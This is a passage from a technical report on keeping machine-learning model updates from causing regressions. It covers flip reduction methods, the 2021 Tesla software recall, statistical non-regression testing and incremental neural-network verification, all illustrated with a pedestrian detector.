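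If a maker knew which inputs were likely to flip, the device could keep using the old version for those. Yan and colleagues found that low confidence did not clearly separate flips from other images. Sheng and Lu looked for better signals in language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using five updates within the same model families and six benchmarks of multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. The new model's confidence was the best signal for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. For harder mathematics and programming, the best signal was most often the difference between the two versions' probabilities for the same text.

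The old model's confidence only partly predicted which questions would flip. In 74% to 84% of comparisons on one multiple-choice benchmark, the old model was less confident about a flipped question than an unflipped one. On one programming benchmark the figure ranged from 44% to 64%, where guessing would give 50%. Sheng and Lu then sent the 10% of requests with the highest estimated risk back to the old model. Doing this also discards some of the new model's correct answers, so only one of the three updates they discuss showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points. These results concern language models and may not hold for a pedestrian detector. A car that used this approach would also need enough memory and computing power for both versions.

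### Training for fewer flips

Makers can reduce flips during training instead. Most of the methods build on distillation, in which a new model learns partly by imitating the outputs of another model. Ordinary distillation also copies the old model's mistakes. Yan and colleagues therefore developed focal distillation, which puts more weight on examples that the old model got right. Training minimises

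L = L_new + λ Σ (α + β·cᵢ) · ½‖zᵢ − zᵢ*‖²

where L_new is the ordinary training error, zᵢ and zᵢ* are the new and old models' raw scores for example i, and λ sets the overall importance of imitation. The value cᵢ is 1 if the old model was right and 0 if it was wrong. With α = 1 and β = 5, imitation counts six times as much where the old model was right. The balance matters. Imitating only the old model's correct answers reduced flips from 6.44% to just 5.25%, and raising β to 20 increased them to 6.94%.

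Yan and colleagues also tried ensembles, in which several separately trained networks process the same image and the system averages their scores. Averaging cancels out much of the randomness of individual training runs. They got their lowest flip rate when the old and new versions each used 16 networks, and the average error also fell. But 16 networks need 16 times the computation of one, which is unrealistic on a car's computer.

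Weight interpolation adds nothing to the work the device has to do. Schumann and colleagues train the new model from the old one and then mix their parameters:

θ = α·θ_old + (1 − α)·θ_new

With α = 0.6, the toy detector gets weights of 1.6 and 1.4. It now finds both the moving, crouching person whom only the new file found (score 0.10) and the person standing almost still whom only the old file found (score 0.08). The maker can adjust α without retraining. In a real network, the method depends on the new model having started from the old one, because otherwise the two sets of parameters may be so different that a mixture of them performs badly. Mixing also doesn't always help, and it did not improve the flip rate when Schumann and colleagues added a fourth category to a classifier of news articles.

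To handle new categories, Ricci and colleagues use margin-preserving training, which adds a fixed bonus to the new categories' scores during training. This makes the new categories easier to recognise, so the network must score the old ones higher to compensate. The bonus is removed when the network is in use, and the boundaries between categories then favour the old ones. On its own, this would make the network weak on the new categories, so it is also trained by focal distillation from two models, the old one and a new one trained in the ordinary way. The maker has to train that extra model and find a suitable size for the bonus.

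Robustness-congruent training, developed by Angioni and colleagues, extends focal distillation to altered images. It starts from a new model that is more robust than the old one and continues to train it on adversarial examples. One term in the training loss keeps the result close to the starting model, and another pulls it towards the old model on altered images that the old model classified correctly.

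The table compares ordinary retraining or replacement (before the arrow) with each method (after it). Most of the rows can't be compared with each other because their tests differ too much.

| Method | Source | Update | Negative flip rate | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focal distillation | Yan and colleagues | Same network retrained on ImageNet | 6.44% → 2.35% | 30.29% → 30.47% |
| Ensembles of 16 networks | Yan and colleagues | Same network retrained on ImageNet | 6.44% → 1.70% | 30.29% → 25.98% |
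| Weight interpolation | Schumann and colleagues | More data for a classifier of banking questions | 3.0% → 0.8% | 13.8% → 14.5% |
| Margin-preserving training | Ricci and colleagues | Number of ImageNet categories doubled | 9.15% → 6.09% | 32.88% → 32.76% |
| Robustness-congruent training | Angioni and colleagues | Average of ten updates on small images | 2.9% → 1.9% | 12.1% → 10.4% |

The loss of accuracy looks small here, but it can be much larger when the new version is a big improvement. When Yan and colleagues combined a larger network with more training data, the ordinary new model reduced the error rate from about 35% to 23.8%. Focal distillation lowered the flip rate from 3.56% to 2.44% but raised the error rate to 27.9%, losing about a third of the improvement. Compared with an ordinary new model, a pedestrian detector trained this way could miss fewer of the people the old version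 would have found but more people in total.

Reducing one kind of regression can increase another. In the ten updates that Angioni and colleagues studied, focal distillation on unaltered images lowered the ordinary flip rate by an average of 1.58 percentage points but raised the rate of robustness flips by 11.05 points. In the worst case, the error rate on adversarial examples rose from about 41% to 84%. Some of these increases may come from the additional training on unaltered images rather than the distillation itself. Robustness-congruent training avoided these increases but reduced robustness flips by only 0.18 points.

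All these experiments used classifiers, which choose a category for a whole image or text, whereas a pedestrian detector must also locate the person. The tests also treated all flips as equally bad. A carmaker could give critical examples more weight in the distillation term, but it would still have to check the result against its list, since none of the methods eliminated flips.

### Tesla's withdrawn release of October 2021

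Late on Saturday, October 23, 2021, Tesla sent a new version of its driver-assistance software to a limited group of early-access owners. The next morning, owners began reporting false collision warnings and unexpected automatic braking. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the release for cars that had not yet installed it. In affected cars, it switched off the warning and braking functions, restored earlier software, or did both. Fox Business' *Tesla 'software communication error' prompts recall of nearly 12,000 US vehicles* identifies the withdrawn version as 10.3 and the restored one as 10.2. Tesla reproduced the fault by Sunday evening, began sending out a corrected version on Monday and decided on a recall on Tuesday. According to Claims Journal (2021), NHTSA had asked the company weeks earlier why it had not issued a recall for earlier changes to its Autopilot software.

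Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), filed with NHTSA on October 29, gives the number of cars as 11,704. In an amended version of December 22, Tesla raised the number to 11,728 and listed 39 customer reports that were or might be related to the fault. The company knew of no crashes or injuries.

According to the filing, the cause was a fault in communication between two of the car's chips, although at first sight this looks like an update that made a learned function worse. When a car woke from one of two standby modes, in which one of the chips sleeps to save power, the new software could interrupt communication between that chip and the other. The neural networks that process video on that chip then ran less consistently than they should have. As a result, the system could calculate negative speeds for other vehicles, presumably as if they were coming towards the car,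 and respond with a warning or by braking. The correction restored communication between the chips. Tesla does not say whether the release also contained new parameters, but its explanation does not involve them.

A count of flips could easily have missed this fault. On a laboratory computer, the old and new networks might both have given perfect answers for the same recorded images, because the communication problem would not have occurred there. They could also have passed every test of average accuracy, subgroups, critical images, harm and robustness. To reveal the regression, engineers would have had to test the whole vehicle by waking it from standby and then driving it near other vehicles.

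The emergency response also involved a regression. Tesla deliberately switched off automatic braking in some cars, which briefly removed a protection they had before the update. This stopped the false braking, which could have caused rear-end collisions, but it also meant those cars could not brake automatically for a real obstacle.

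## Testing for non-regression by sampling

The 90 negative and 140 positive flips come from 10,000 images, but the carmaker needs to know how versions A and B compare on everything the fleet will encounter. A sample can only give an approximate answer. Its accuracy depends on how many images the carmaker tests, how it chose them and how often it has used them before.

### Finding no loss and ruling one out

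If A and B were equally accurate in the field, each flip would be as likely to be positive as negative, like the toss of a coin. McNemar's test measures how far the counts depart from an even split. It uses only the cases on which two methods disagree, as *Operating with Data*, a statistics guide for heart surgeons, explains with a comparison of two kinds of heart scan. For the detector,

χ² = (140 − 90)² / (140 + 90) ≈ 10.9

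Two equally accurate versions would produce a value this large only about once in a thousand tests, so B is almost certainly better on average for images like these. But this result doesn't show whether B is better in rare critical cases. If one image in 10,000 showed a child stepping out from between parked cars, a random sample of 10,000 would have a 37% chance of containing no such image, and one or two of them would hardly affect the total.

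A non-significant result doesn't show that an update caused no regression. Suppose 200 of the images show wheelchair users, and B has seven negative and three positive flips on them. McNemar's test gives 1.6, well below the 3.84 needed for significance at the usual 5% level, so the maker could truthfully report that it found no significant difference. But B's error rate on these images was two percentage points higher, and the true loss could plausibly be as high as 4.6 points. With only 20 images, the maker would have been even less likely to find a difference, so a rule of releasing B unless a test detects a loss rewards makers for testing less.

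A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the new version. The maker first chooses a margin M, the largest loss it is prepared to tolerate. The test then starts from the assumption that B is worse than A by at least M, and B passes only if the data make this implausible. With b negative flips and c positive flips among n images, the estimated rise in the error rate is d = (b − c)/n, and B passes with a 5% risk of error if

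d + 1.645 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n < M

For all 10,000 images, the left side is −0.25 points, so B passes with any margin. For the 8,000 images in good light, which had 70 negative and 40 positive flips, it is 0.59 points, so B would fail there even with a margin of 0.5 points.

Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, simulated how the choice of test affects whether a harmful update is released. Their update lost 2.2 points in one of 32 subgroups, exceeding the 2-point margin, and did well in the others. With 512 examples per subgroup, a rule that blocked only statistically significant harm released the update in 99.7% of trials, while a non-inferiority test released it in 2.6%.

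With a single subgroup, the first rule released the update in 92.7% of trials. It became more lenient as subgroups were added because it required stronger evidence of harm from each one to limit false alarms. The non-inferiority test needs no such correction, because a harmful update is released only if it passes in the subgroup it harms, and the chance of that is at most 5% however many other subgroups there are. But a good update also has to pass in every subgroup, which gets harder as their number grows.

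Testers can set a separate margin for each kind of error. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* reports a study that tested separately whether AI found as many cancers as human readers and whether it cleared as many healthy cases. The researchers set a margin of five percentage points in advance for both, and planned to test for superiority only after showing non-inferiority. A carmaker could likewise set one margin for missed pedestrians and another for false alarms. These margins depend on how much harm the maker and its regulators will accept, so they can't be derived statistically.

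### How many images the maker needs

Suppose the maker wants to rule out a loss of 0.2 points, and A and B give different answers for 2.3% of images, as in the example. It accepts a 5% chance of passing a version that is worse by the full margin, and wants an 80% chance of passing one that is exactly as good as A. The number of images is then approximately

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.023 / 0.002² ≈ 35,500

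The first two numbers are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. Other approximations give slightly different answers. For example, the formula in *Evaluation of different methods for the diagnosis of primary caries lesions*, a dental trial protocol, gives about 38,600 because it adds the margin to one of the flip rates.

The number of images needed depends heavily on the true difference between A and B. The maker needs about 2,900 if B is really 0.5 points better, but about 142,000 if B is 0.1 points worse, which is still within the margin. If the two versions are equally good, halving the margin also raises the number to 142,000. Pairing, or testing both versions on the same images, reduces the number needed. If the maker tested A and B on different images, and each had an error rate of 2%, it would need about 60,600 images for each version.

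A small test set can make it impossible to approve any update. Zhang and colleagues tried their procedure on real networks that read handwritten digits, using 35 to 37 test images per digit and a margin of three points. Every update failed, including some that improved average accuracy. Their statistical bound is strict because it makes few assumptions. An update that scored exactly the same as the old version would have needed about 6,700 images per digit to pass.

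These calculations assume that the images are independent, but ten consecutive video frames of the same pedestrian provide much less evidence than images of ten different pedestrians. If each encounter contributes m frames whose results have a correlation of r, then n frames provide as much evidence as about n / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent images. With ten frames per encounter and a correlation of 0.5, 35,500 frames are equivalent to about 6,500 independent images. The breast screening study made a similar correction because the same pairs of readers had judged many of the cases.

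The maker needs labels only for the images on which the two versions give different answers. When the answers match, both versions are right or both are wrong, so the image doesn't affect the difference in their accuracy. With 35,500 images and a disagreement rate of 2.3%, people need to label only about 820.

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) uses the share of inputs on which the two versions disagree to reduce labelling. The error rate can't rise by more than this share, so if the share is clearly below the margin, the update passes without any labels. Otherwise, people label randomly chosen disagreements until the result is clear. With a margin of one percentage point, 56% of the tests of harmless updates finished without labels. Tests of harmless updates with more disagreement needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when people labelled every input. The updates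 were to text, document and image classifiers, and many were very small, such as storing the parameters with less precision. Version B disagrees with A too often to pass without labels at a margin of 0.2 points.

*Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) adapts the label-free test to updates meant to change many answers. Before training, the developers declare where the changes should occur, and the test checks that the old and new versions rarely disagree anywhere else. If the carmaker had declared that B would change results only in poor light, the 110 flips on 8,000 images in good light would have shown that the update affected more than intended.

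### Rare critical cases

For a critical subgroup, the maker hopes to see no failures at all. That still leaves room for a substantial failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering et al., 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a given complication. *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (Cook, 2010) gives the example of a proofreader who finds no typos in 20 pages. Up to 15% of the book's pages could still contain one.

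Suppose the maker has 300 independent recordings of children stepping out from between parked cars, and B detects the child in all of them. The true miss rate could still be as high as 1%. If the fleet encounters 50,000 such scenes a year, B could miss the child in up to 500 of them. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the maker would need about 30,000 recordings with no misses. A single miss in n recordings raises the upper bound on the miss rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, or 1.6% for 300 recordings.

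The rule also applies to negative flips. If A handled all 300 scenes and B has no negative flips on them, the negative flip rate in such scenes could still be 1%. 300 computer-generated variations of one recording are not 300 independent trials, because all of them may be easy for the same reason.

### Stopping early

Stopping as soon as the result looks clear makes an ordinary significance test more likely to give a false positive. Engineers want to stop early because tests on a track with a moving dummy are expensive. If they test at the 5% level after each tenth of the data and stop at the first significant result, the chance of finding a difference between two equal versions rises to about 19%. Adding trials when a result is almost significant also raises this chance.

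Sequential tests allow engineers to check the results repeatedly as trials accumulate. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, developed one for comparing a robot's new control software with the old, where researchers can often run only 10 to 60 trials. Engineers set the maximum number of trials and the total risk of error in advance, and the method spreads that risk over the trials. It needed up to 32% fewer trials than the best existing sequential methods.

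Allowing testers to stop early need not weaken a test. Koning and van Meer (2025) prove in *Anytime Validity is Free* that any valid test with a fixed number of observations has a sequential version that gives the same result if the testers collect all the data. In a related approach, described in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (Holmes and Walker, 2026), testers calculate at each step the probability that the full test would find an effect if there were none in the remaining data, and stop once this probability is high enough.

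Balachandran's method is also sequential and can run on live data. In experiments with updates that were at least two points worse, it raised the alarm within 5,000 inputs in 651 of 660 cases. It was less reliable when the inputs changed suddenly during the test, with its 95% interval missing the true value at some point in 15.9% of runs. Restarting the calculation every 2,000 inputs reduced the misses to 6.5% of the restarted periods.

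### Using the same test set again

So far, B has been a single candidate that the maker chose before the test. If the maker instead trains 20 candidates and picks the one with the best test score, part of that score is luck. Even if all 20 were exactly as good as A, the one picked would typically appear 0.2 to 0.3 points better on 10,000 images.

Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, measured how often this kind of luck misleads developers. In five collections of prediction tasks, 12.5% to 25.6% of the updates that developers would have accepted for scoring higher were no better on new data, or were worse. Among gains of half a point or less, the figure was 38% to 64%. The remedy was to choose each update on two thirds of the data and judge it on the rest, rotating the parts, and to accept only gains clearly above a minimum. This reduced the share of false improvements to at most 1.7%. The datasets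 were much smaller than 10,000 images, so the half-point gain of a version B chosen in advance is more trustworthy than one might infer from these figures.

Developers can also fit later versions to a test set without training on it. They try changes and keep those that raise the score, including some that help only on those images. Using a new test set for every version would address this, but labelling so many images is expensive.

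Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, present a system that calculates how large a test set must be to stay reliable over a given number of uses. The user states a condition, such as "the new version must be at least two points more accurate", along with a tolerance for estimation error and a required reliability. Developers learn only whether each version passed. The system raises an alarm when the test set has reached its limit, after which developers may use its images for development.

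For a simple condition on the new version's accuracy, the required number of images is

n = ln(N/δ) / (2ε²)

where ε is the tolerance, δ is the accepted risk that any of the results is wrong by more than ε, and N is the number of possibilities the guarantee has to cover. For one test, N is 1. For 32 tests whose results the developers never see, N is 32. If they learn after each test whether the version passed, each result can influence what they try next. There are then 2³² possible sequences of results, and the guarantee must hold for all of them. Because N is inside a logarithm, the number of images grows much more slowly than N does. The table shows the requirements for a tolerance of one point and a reliability of 99.99%.

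| Condition tested 32 times | Developers don't see results | Developers see pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| New version's accuracy is above a set level | 63,381 | 156,956 |
| New version is better than the old one | 267,385 | 641,684 |
| Same, if the versions differ on at most 10% of inputs | about 29,000 | about 67,000 |

Renggli and colleagues also save work by labelling only the examples on which the old and new versions disagree, which takes 2,188 labels per version in the last case. Replacing the test set as soon as a version passes is another option, which lets developers see the results without needing a larger set than if the results were hidden. But a tolerance of one percentage point is too coarse for a pedestrian detector with an error rate of 2%. Tightening it to 0.2 points multiplies the figures in the first row by 25, to between 1.6 and 3.9 million images.

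The standard correction is wasteful partly because it guards against very unlikely sequences of results. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022), which has several authors from the US Food and Drug Administration, describes less wasteful corrections. When a version passes, these procedures make the error allowance from its test available to later tests. They also take into account that successive versions are usually similar. In experiments, they approved substantially more good updates than the standard correction while controlling the error rate.

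All these guarantees assume that developers learn nothing except whether a version passed. If an engineer looks at the 90 negative flips and colleagues train version C to fix them, those images no longer provide independent evidence about C. The maker therefore needs two collections, one that engineers can study and another that they never see.

### Small losses that add up

Small permitted losses can add up over successive releases, even if every test uses fresh images. If the maker compares each version only with the one before, a margin of 0.5 points would allow ten updates to lose up to 5 points, raising the detector's error rate from 2% to 7%. Every update losing the full 0.5 points is very unlikely, because a version that much worse passes the test only one time in 20. But with 23,000 paired images, a version that is 0.25 points worse passes about 80% of the time, and ten such updates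 would raise the error rate to 4.5%.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) call this bio-creep in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. The term comes from drug testing, where each new drug may have to be only about as good as the last. They simulated a maker that keeps proposing new versions of a diagnostic program. A version was acceptable if neither its sensitivity (the share of sick patients it finds) nor its specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) fell by more than five points, and at least one improved.

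In one simulation, each proposal was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one proposal to the next. In another, the proposals improved for a while and then alternately got worse and better. The table shows the sensitivity of the version in use at the end.

| Approval policy | Gradually worsening proposals | Rising and falling proposals |
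|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the current version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each candidate with only the current version allowed bio-creep in the first simulation. Comparing with a fixed reference stopped it, but did poorly in the second simulation, because once the program had become much better than the original, it could lose most of the improvement and still pass. The carmaker should therefore compare each candidate with both version A and the best version it has released since. Comparing with every approved version worked well in both simulations, but when every proposal was a large improvement, it gave a lower average sensitivity over the whole period (75.3%) than comparing with only the current version (77.1%).

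The risk of wrong decisions also accumulates. If ten unacceptable versions each have a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one gets through is about 40%. Balachandran divides a total risk of 5% among all future updates, giving each one a smaller share than the last. This limits the chance of a false pass, but not the total loss that the margins allow. Zhang and colleagues point out that a maker needs a separate limit on that total, or a fixed reference. Feng, Emerson and Simon doubt that an automatic policy can control errors indefinitely without blocking too many good updates, and suggest a full expert review every couple of years.

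### Whether the test images represent the field

The calculations apply only to scenes like those in the test set. In the running example, 20% of the images show poor light, where B reduced the error rate by 4 percentage points, and the rest show good light, where B raised it by 0.375 points. If poor light makes up only 5% of what the fleet's cameras see, B raises the overall error rate by about 0.16 points. B lowers the overall rate only if that share is above about 8.6%. McNemar's test could therefore show a highly significant improvement even though B makes more errors in the fleet, simply because the maker collected too many dark images.

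Collecting images after failures distorts the comparison even more. If the maker selects scenes because version A got them wrong, B can't have any negative flips on them and will look better whatever its quality. If cars upload recordings only after they brake hard or their sensors disagree, the data will also have gaps, because a pedestrian whom every sensor missed may trigger neither condition. To estimate average performance, the maker needs some recordings from randomly chosen moments. It can then add critical scenes as a separate group.

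Conditions also change over time. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that the usual methods for controlling errors over a series of updates work only if the data distribution stays the same. Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated changing conditions in which different versions were better at different times. Their strict policy approved versions that did well when tested but badly later, and average sensitivity was 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for never updating.

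### Replay and simulation

A recording is a good way to test whether version B finds a person in a given image, but it stops being realistic once B would have driven the car differently. Suppose version A noticed a pedestrian late, and B would have braked two seconds earlier. With B, the car would have been slower and further back, and the pedestrian might have reacted differently, but the recording shows only what the camera saw while A was driving.

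Open-loop tests use fixed recordings, while closed-loop tests use a simulated world that responds to the system's actions. Their results differ partly because only closed-loop tests reveal the build-up of errors. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives several other reasons. Open-loop tests can penalise a sensible manoeuvre because the human driver in the recording chose a different one, and closed-loop results depend on the simulator, the vehicle controls and chance.

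In closed-loop tests on *WorkIng* (2026), a construction-zone benchmark, two driving systems had almost the same overall score, but one got further along its routes by driving more aggressively, and the other broke fewer rules. Replay couldn't have revealed this trade-off, because the recording determines how far the car gets.

Some open-loop scores predict closed-loop results much better than others. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published results for various driving systems. Across seven systems, the distance between the planned path and a human's path had no significant correlation with the closed-loop driving score. Across eight, a newer open-loop score that accounts for collisions, leaving the road and progress had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop score. But the system with the best collision score ranked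 third in the open-loop ranking and only fifth in the closed-loop ranking, which Wang and colleagues attribute to overly cautious driving.

That correlation holds across very different systems, whereas a carmaker has to compare two similar versions of the same system. Wang and colleagues mention Waymo research that found a regular relationship between open-loop error and closed-loop failures within a single family of networks as data and computing power increased. But in *ContinualDrive*, updates sometimes brought a planner's paths closer to the human's while its driving got worse. A better open-loop score is therefore not enough to show that an update is safe.

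There are compromises between the two approaches. *DriveE2E* (2025) generates new camera images as the tested car moves, but other road users follow their recorded paths. If the car brakes earlier than in the recording, a vehicle behind may drive straight into it, and the test would penalise a version that was right to brake. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes tests on real recordings supplemented with artificial views from places the car might have reached. The results correlated strongly with those of a closed-loop simulator, which runs the planner 80 times for each eight-second scene.

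The testing software can also change the results. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that revising the software changed which tests a model passed, although its parameters stayed the same. The maker should therefore run A and B in the same version of the simulator, with the same scenes and random events. The maker can also check the simulator against A's record on the road. If A detects people in poor light much more reliably in simulation than in traffic, the maker has little reason to trust the simulator's results for B in poor light.

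## Proving non-regression formally

However many recordings version B passes, sampling can never rule out a miss. A formal proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once. Engineers choose a region of inputs and a property of the output, and a program called a verifier tries to show that

for every x in X, f(x) is in Y

where f is the network with its parameters fixed, X is the region and Y is the set of acceptable outputs. For a pedestrian detector, X might contain every image that differs from a certain recording by at most 1% in the brightness of each pixel, and Y every output that reports the pedestrian. New parameters make a different f, so an update invalidates the proof unless something in it carries over.

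### Bounds and branches

A detector with three neurons is enough to show how verifiers work. As before, x₁ measures how upright a shape is and x₂ how much it moves, each from 0 to 1. Version A computes

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − 0.5)

s = h₁ − h₂ − 0.3

and reports a pedestrian if s is above zero. The operation max(0, …), known as a ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. Suppose the maker wants to prove that A detects every fairly upright shape, however much it moves. The region is then x₁ from 0.6 to 1 and x₂ from 0 to 1, and the property is s > 0.

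Bound propagation computes the range of each neuron from the ranges of its inputs, one layer at a time. Here h₁ lies between 0.6 and 2, and h₂ between 0 and 0.5, so s is at least 0.6 − 0.5 − 0.3 = −0.2. The property is true, but this bound is too low to prove it because it combines the smallest h₁, which occurs when x₂ is 0, with the largest h₂, which occurs when x₂ is 1.

Branch and bound deals with this by dividing the problem. If x₂ is at most 0.5, h₂ is zero and h₁ is at least 0.6, so s is at least 0.3. If x₂ is at least 0.5, h₁ is at least 1.1 and h₂ is at most 0.5, so s is again at least 0.3. The two halves cover the whole region, which completes the proof. In larger problems, the verifier keeps splitting until it has proved every part or found an actual input that violates the property. Engineers can use such an input directly as an example of a case the detector gets wrong.

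Image networks have thousands of inputs, so verifiers usually split on the neurons instead, treating positive and negative inputs to each ReLU as separate cases. In the worst case, each neuron doubles the number of cases, so 300 neurons would produce about 10⁹⁰.

Tighter bounds reduce the need for splitting. Zonotopes, a widely used kind of bound, track which inputs each neuron depends on. If x₂ is written as 0.5 + 0.5e, with e between −1 and 1, then h₁ contains the term 0.5e, and h₂ always lies within 0.125 of 0.25e + 0.125. Half of the dependence on e cancels in the subtraction, and the bound on s becomes 0.3 to 1.45, which proves the property without a split. Zonotopes are still approximate. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a network of the same size whose output ranges from 0 to 2, while the zonotope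 bound is 0 to 3.

### Reusing the old proof

Now suppose that retraining produces a version B with the same output layer but a different first layer:

h₁ = max(0, 0.9x₁ + 1.2x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − 0.4)

A verifier that starts from scratch has to bound the whole region, fail to prove the property, split the region and bound both halves. Several methods can avoid some of this work.

One way to reuse an old proof is to keep the ranges it established for each layer. Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, check the new network one layer at a time. The old conclusion still holds if, for every layer, all inputs within the layer's stored range give outputs within the next layer's stored range. Each check involves only one layer or a few, and the checks can run in parallel. Suppose the proof for A stored the ranges "h₁ at least 0.5, h₂ at most 0.15" for the half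 with little movement. B's first layer gives h₁ at least 0.54 and h₂ at most 0.1, so it passes, and the output layer has not changed. B would have failed if the proof had stored the tightest possible ranges (h₁ at least 0.6 and h₂ exactly 0), so slightly loose ranges are easier to reuse. When a layer fails, the verifier can widen its range and continue through the later layers until the result fits within a stored range again. If it never does, the verifier has to analyse part of the new network by ordinary methods. In the worst case, when the first layer's range fails, it may have to verify the whole network again.

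Cheng and Yan tried this on a one-tenth-scale model car whose network takes a camera image and outputs the next point to steer towards. They fine-tuned the network four times in succession, and proving the safety property again took 38%, 4%, 5% and 9% of the original time. The first saving was smaller because the original proof had been quick. They also re-proved the property for an unchanged network after new images had produced values outside the original region, and this took between 0.16% and 5.3% of the original time. The second case matters for updates because makers often retrain a network to handle situations outside the region they first considered.

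However, they verified only the layers after the convolutions, because verification tools could not handle the convolutions, which extract features from the image. They kept the convolutions fixed during fine-tuning. For the input region, they used the range of values the convolutions produced on recorded images, plus a buffer. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the method would save if retraining also changed the convolutions.

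A maker can also calculate in advance how far the parameters may move before the proof fails. In version A, s is at least 0.3 throughout the region. If the three biases (the constants added to each neuron's weighted inputs) each change by at most α, h₁ can fall by α, h₂ can rise by α and the output can fall by another α, so s is at least 0.3 − 3α. Any update that changes only the biases, each by less than 0.1, therefore keeps the property and needs no new proof.

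Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, search for the largest such region of parameters around the old ones. The developers then retrain in any way they like and move the result to the nearest point inside the region. If there are several earlier tasks, they use the overlap of the tasks' regions. In tests on image classification, hate-speech detection and adapting a language model to other languages, the method prevented forgetting at least as well as methods without guarantees. *SafeAdapt* (2026) applies the same idea to networks that choose actions and finds a box of parameters within which the network stays safe on its original task.

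The guarantee in *Provably Safe Model Updates* covers average performance on the old task, which Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues estimate from a finite sample with an allowance for error. It therefore doesn't rule out negative flips. A small safe region of parameters also limits what the model can learn, and in the extreme case, a region containing only the old parameters is safe but allows no update.

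Another approach reuses how the old proof split the problem. For version B, the verifier can start with the two halves that worked for A. It finds that s is at least 0.14 in the first half and 0.24 in the second, using two calculations instead of three. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool built on this idea. IVAN also drops splits that barely improved the old bounds and prioritizes those that helped most. In the paper's small worked example, starting again takes nine bounding calculations, reusing the old splits takes five, and IVAN takes three.

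The tests of IVAN covered image classifiers with 512 to 9,508 neurons and the 300-neuron networks of ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions. For the image classifiers, the property to prove was that small changes in pixel values would not change the answer. For ACAS Xu, the properties were rules about the advice over whole ranges of inputs. IVAN was on average 2.4 times as fast as starting the proof again for the image classifiers and 3.8 times for ACAS Xu. In the best single result, the time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7.

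The updates in these tests only rounded the parameters to 16 or 8 bits. The overall speed-up for each image classifier was between 1.9 and 4.4 times with 16-bit rounding, but only between 1.3 and 2.0 times with 8-bit rounding. For one network, reusing all the old splits after 8-bit rounding was slower than starting again. Retraining a detector to find people in poor light could change its parameters much more than rounding does, so these speed-ups may not carry over to version B.

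Ugare and colleagues also prove that the old splits are certain to suffice if only the last layer changes and the change is small enough:

size of the weight change ≤ margin / largest size of the last layer's input

Both sizes are Euclidean norms, and this form applies to a property of a single output. In version A, the margin is 0.3 and the inputs to the last layer are at most 2 and 0.5, so the limit is 0.3/√(2² + 0.5²), or about 0.145. The theorem does not apply to version B because that version changes the first layer.

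*Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (Wei and Liu, 2021) combines several of these savings for networks that keep changing while in use. Wei and Liu reuse old splits, skip the calculation when the change in the weights is within a proven tolerance, and otherwise recalculate only from the first changed layer. Their methods are up to 100 times as fast as verifying from scratch, although that figure covers changes in the inputs as well as in the network.

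*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier that speeds up a series of proofs about one unchanged network by up to 1.9 times. It records combinations of active and inactive neurons that it has found to be impossible, and skips them when it checks a narrower version of the same question. An update can make those combinations possible. In version A, the second neuron can never be active when x₂ is below 0.5, but in version B it is active from 0.4 upwards. The method could help the carmaker prove many properties of B, but it cannot transfer a proof from A to B.

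### Bounding the difference between two versions

Separate proofs about A and B are a poor way to compare them. In the region of upright shapes, simple bound propagation gives a range of −0.2 to 1.7 for A's score and −0.36 to 1.8 for B's. Subtracting A's range from B's shows only that the difference lies between −2.06 and 2. Even exact ranges would give a wide range for the difference, because the subtraction pairs B's score for one shape with A's score for another.

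Differential verification follows both networks together, on the same input, and bounds the difference between matching neurons. If x and x′ are the values that reach a layer in the old and new versions, the difference after multiplying by the weights and adding the biases is

(W′x′ + b′) − (Wx + b) = W′(x′ − x) + (W′ − W)x + (b′ − b)

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the other two add the effect of this layer's changes. If the parameters have changed little, all three terms are small. In the example, the change in h₁ is −0.1x₁ + 0.2x₂, which lies between −0.1 and 0.14. The change in h₂ lies between 0 and 0.1, so B's score differs from A's by between −0.2 and 0.14. Since A's score is at least 0.3 throughout the region, B's is at least 0.1. The old proof and the bound on the difference together prove the property for B.

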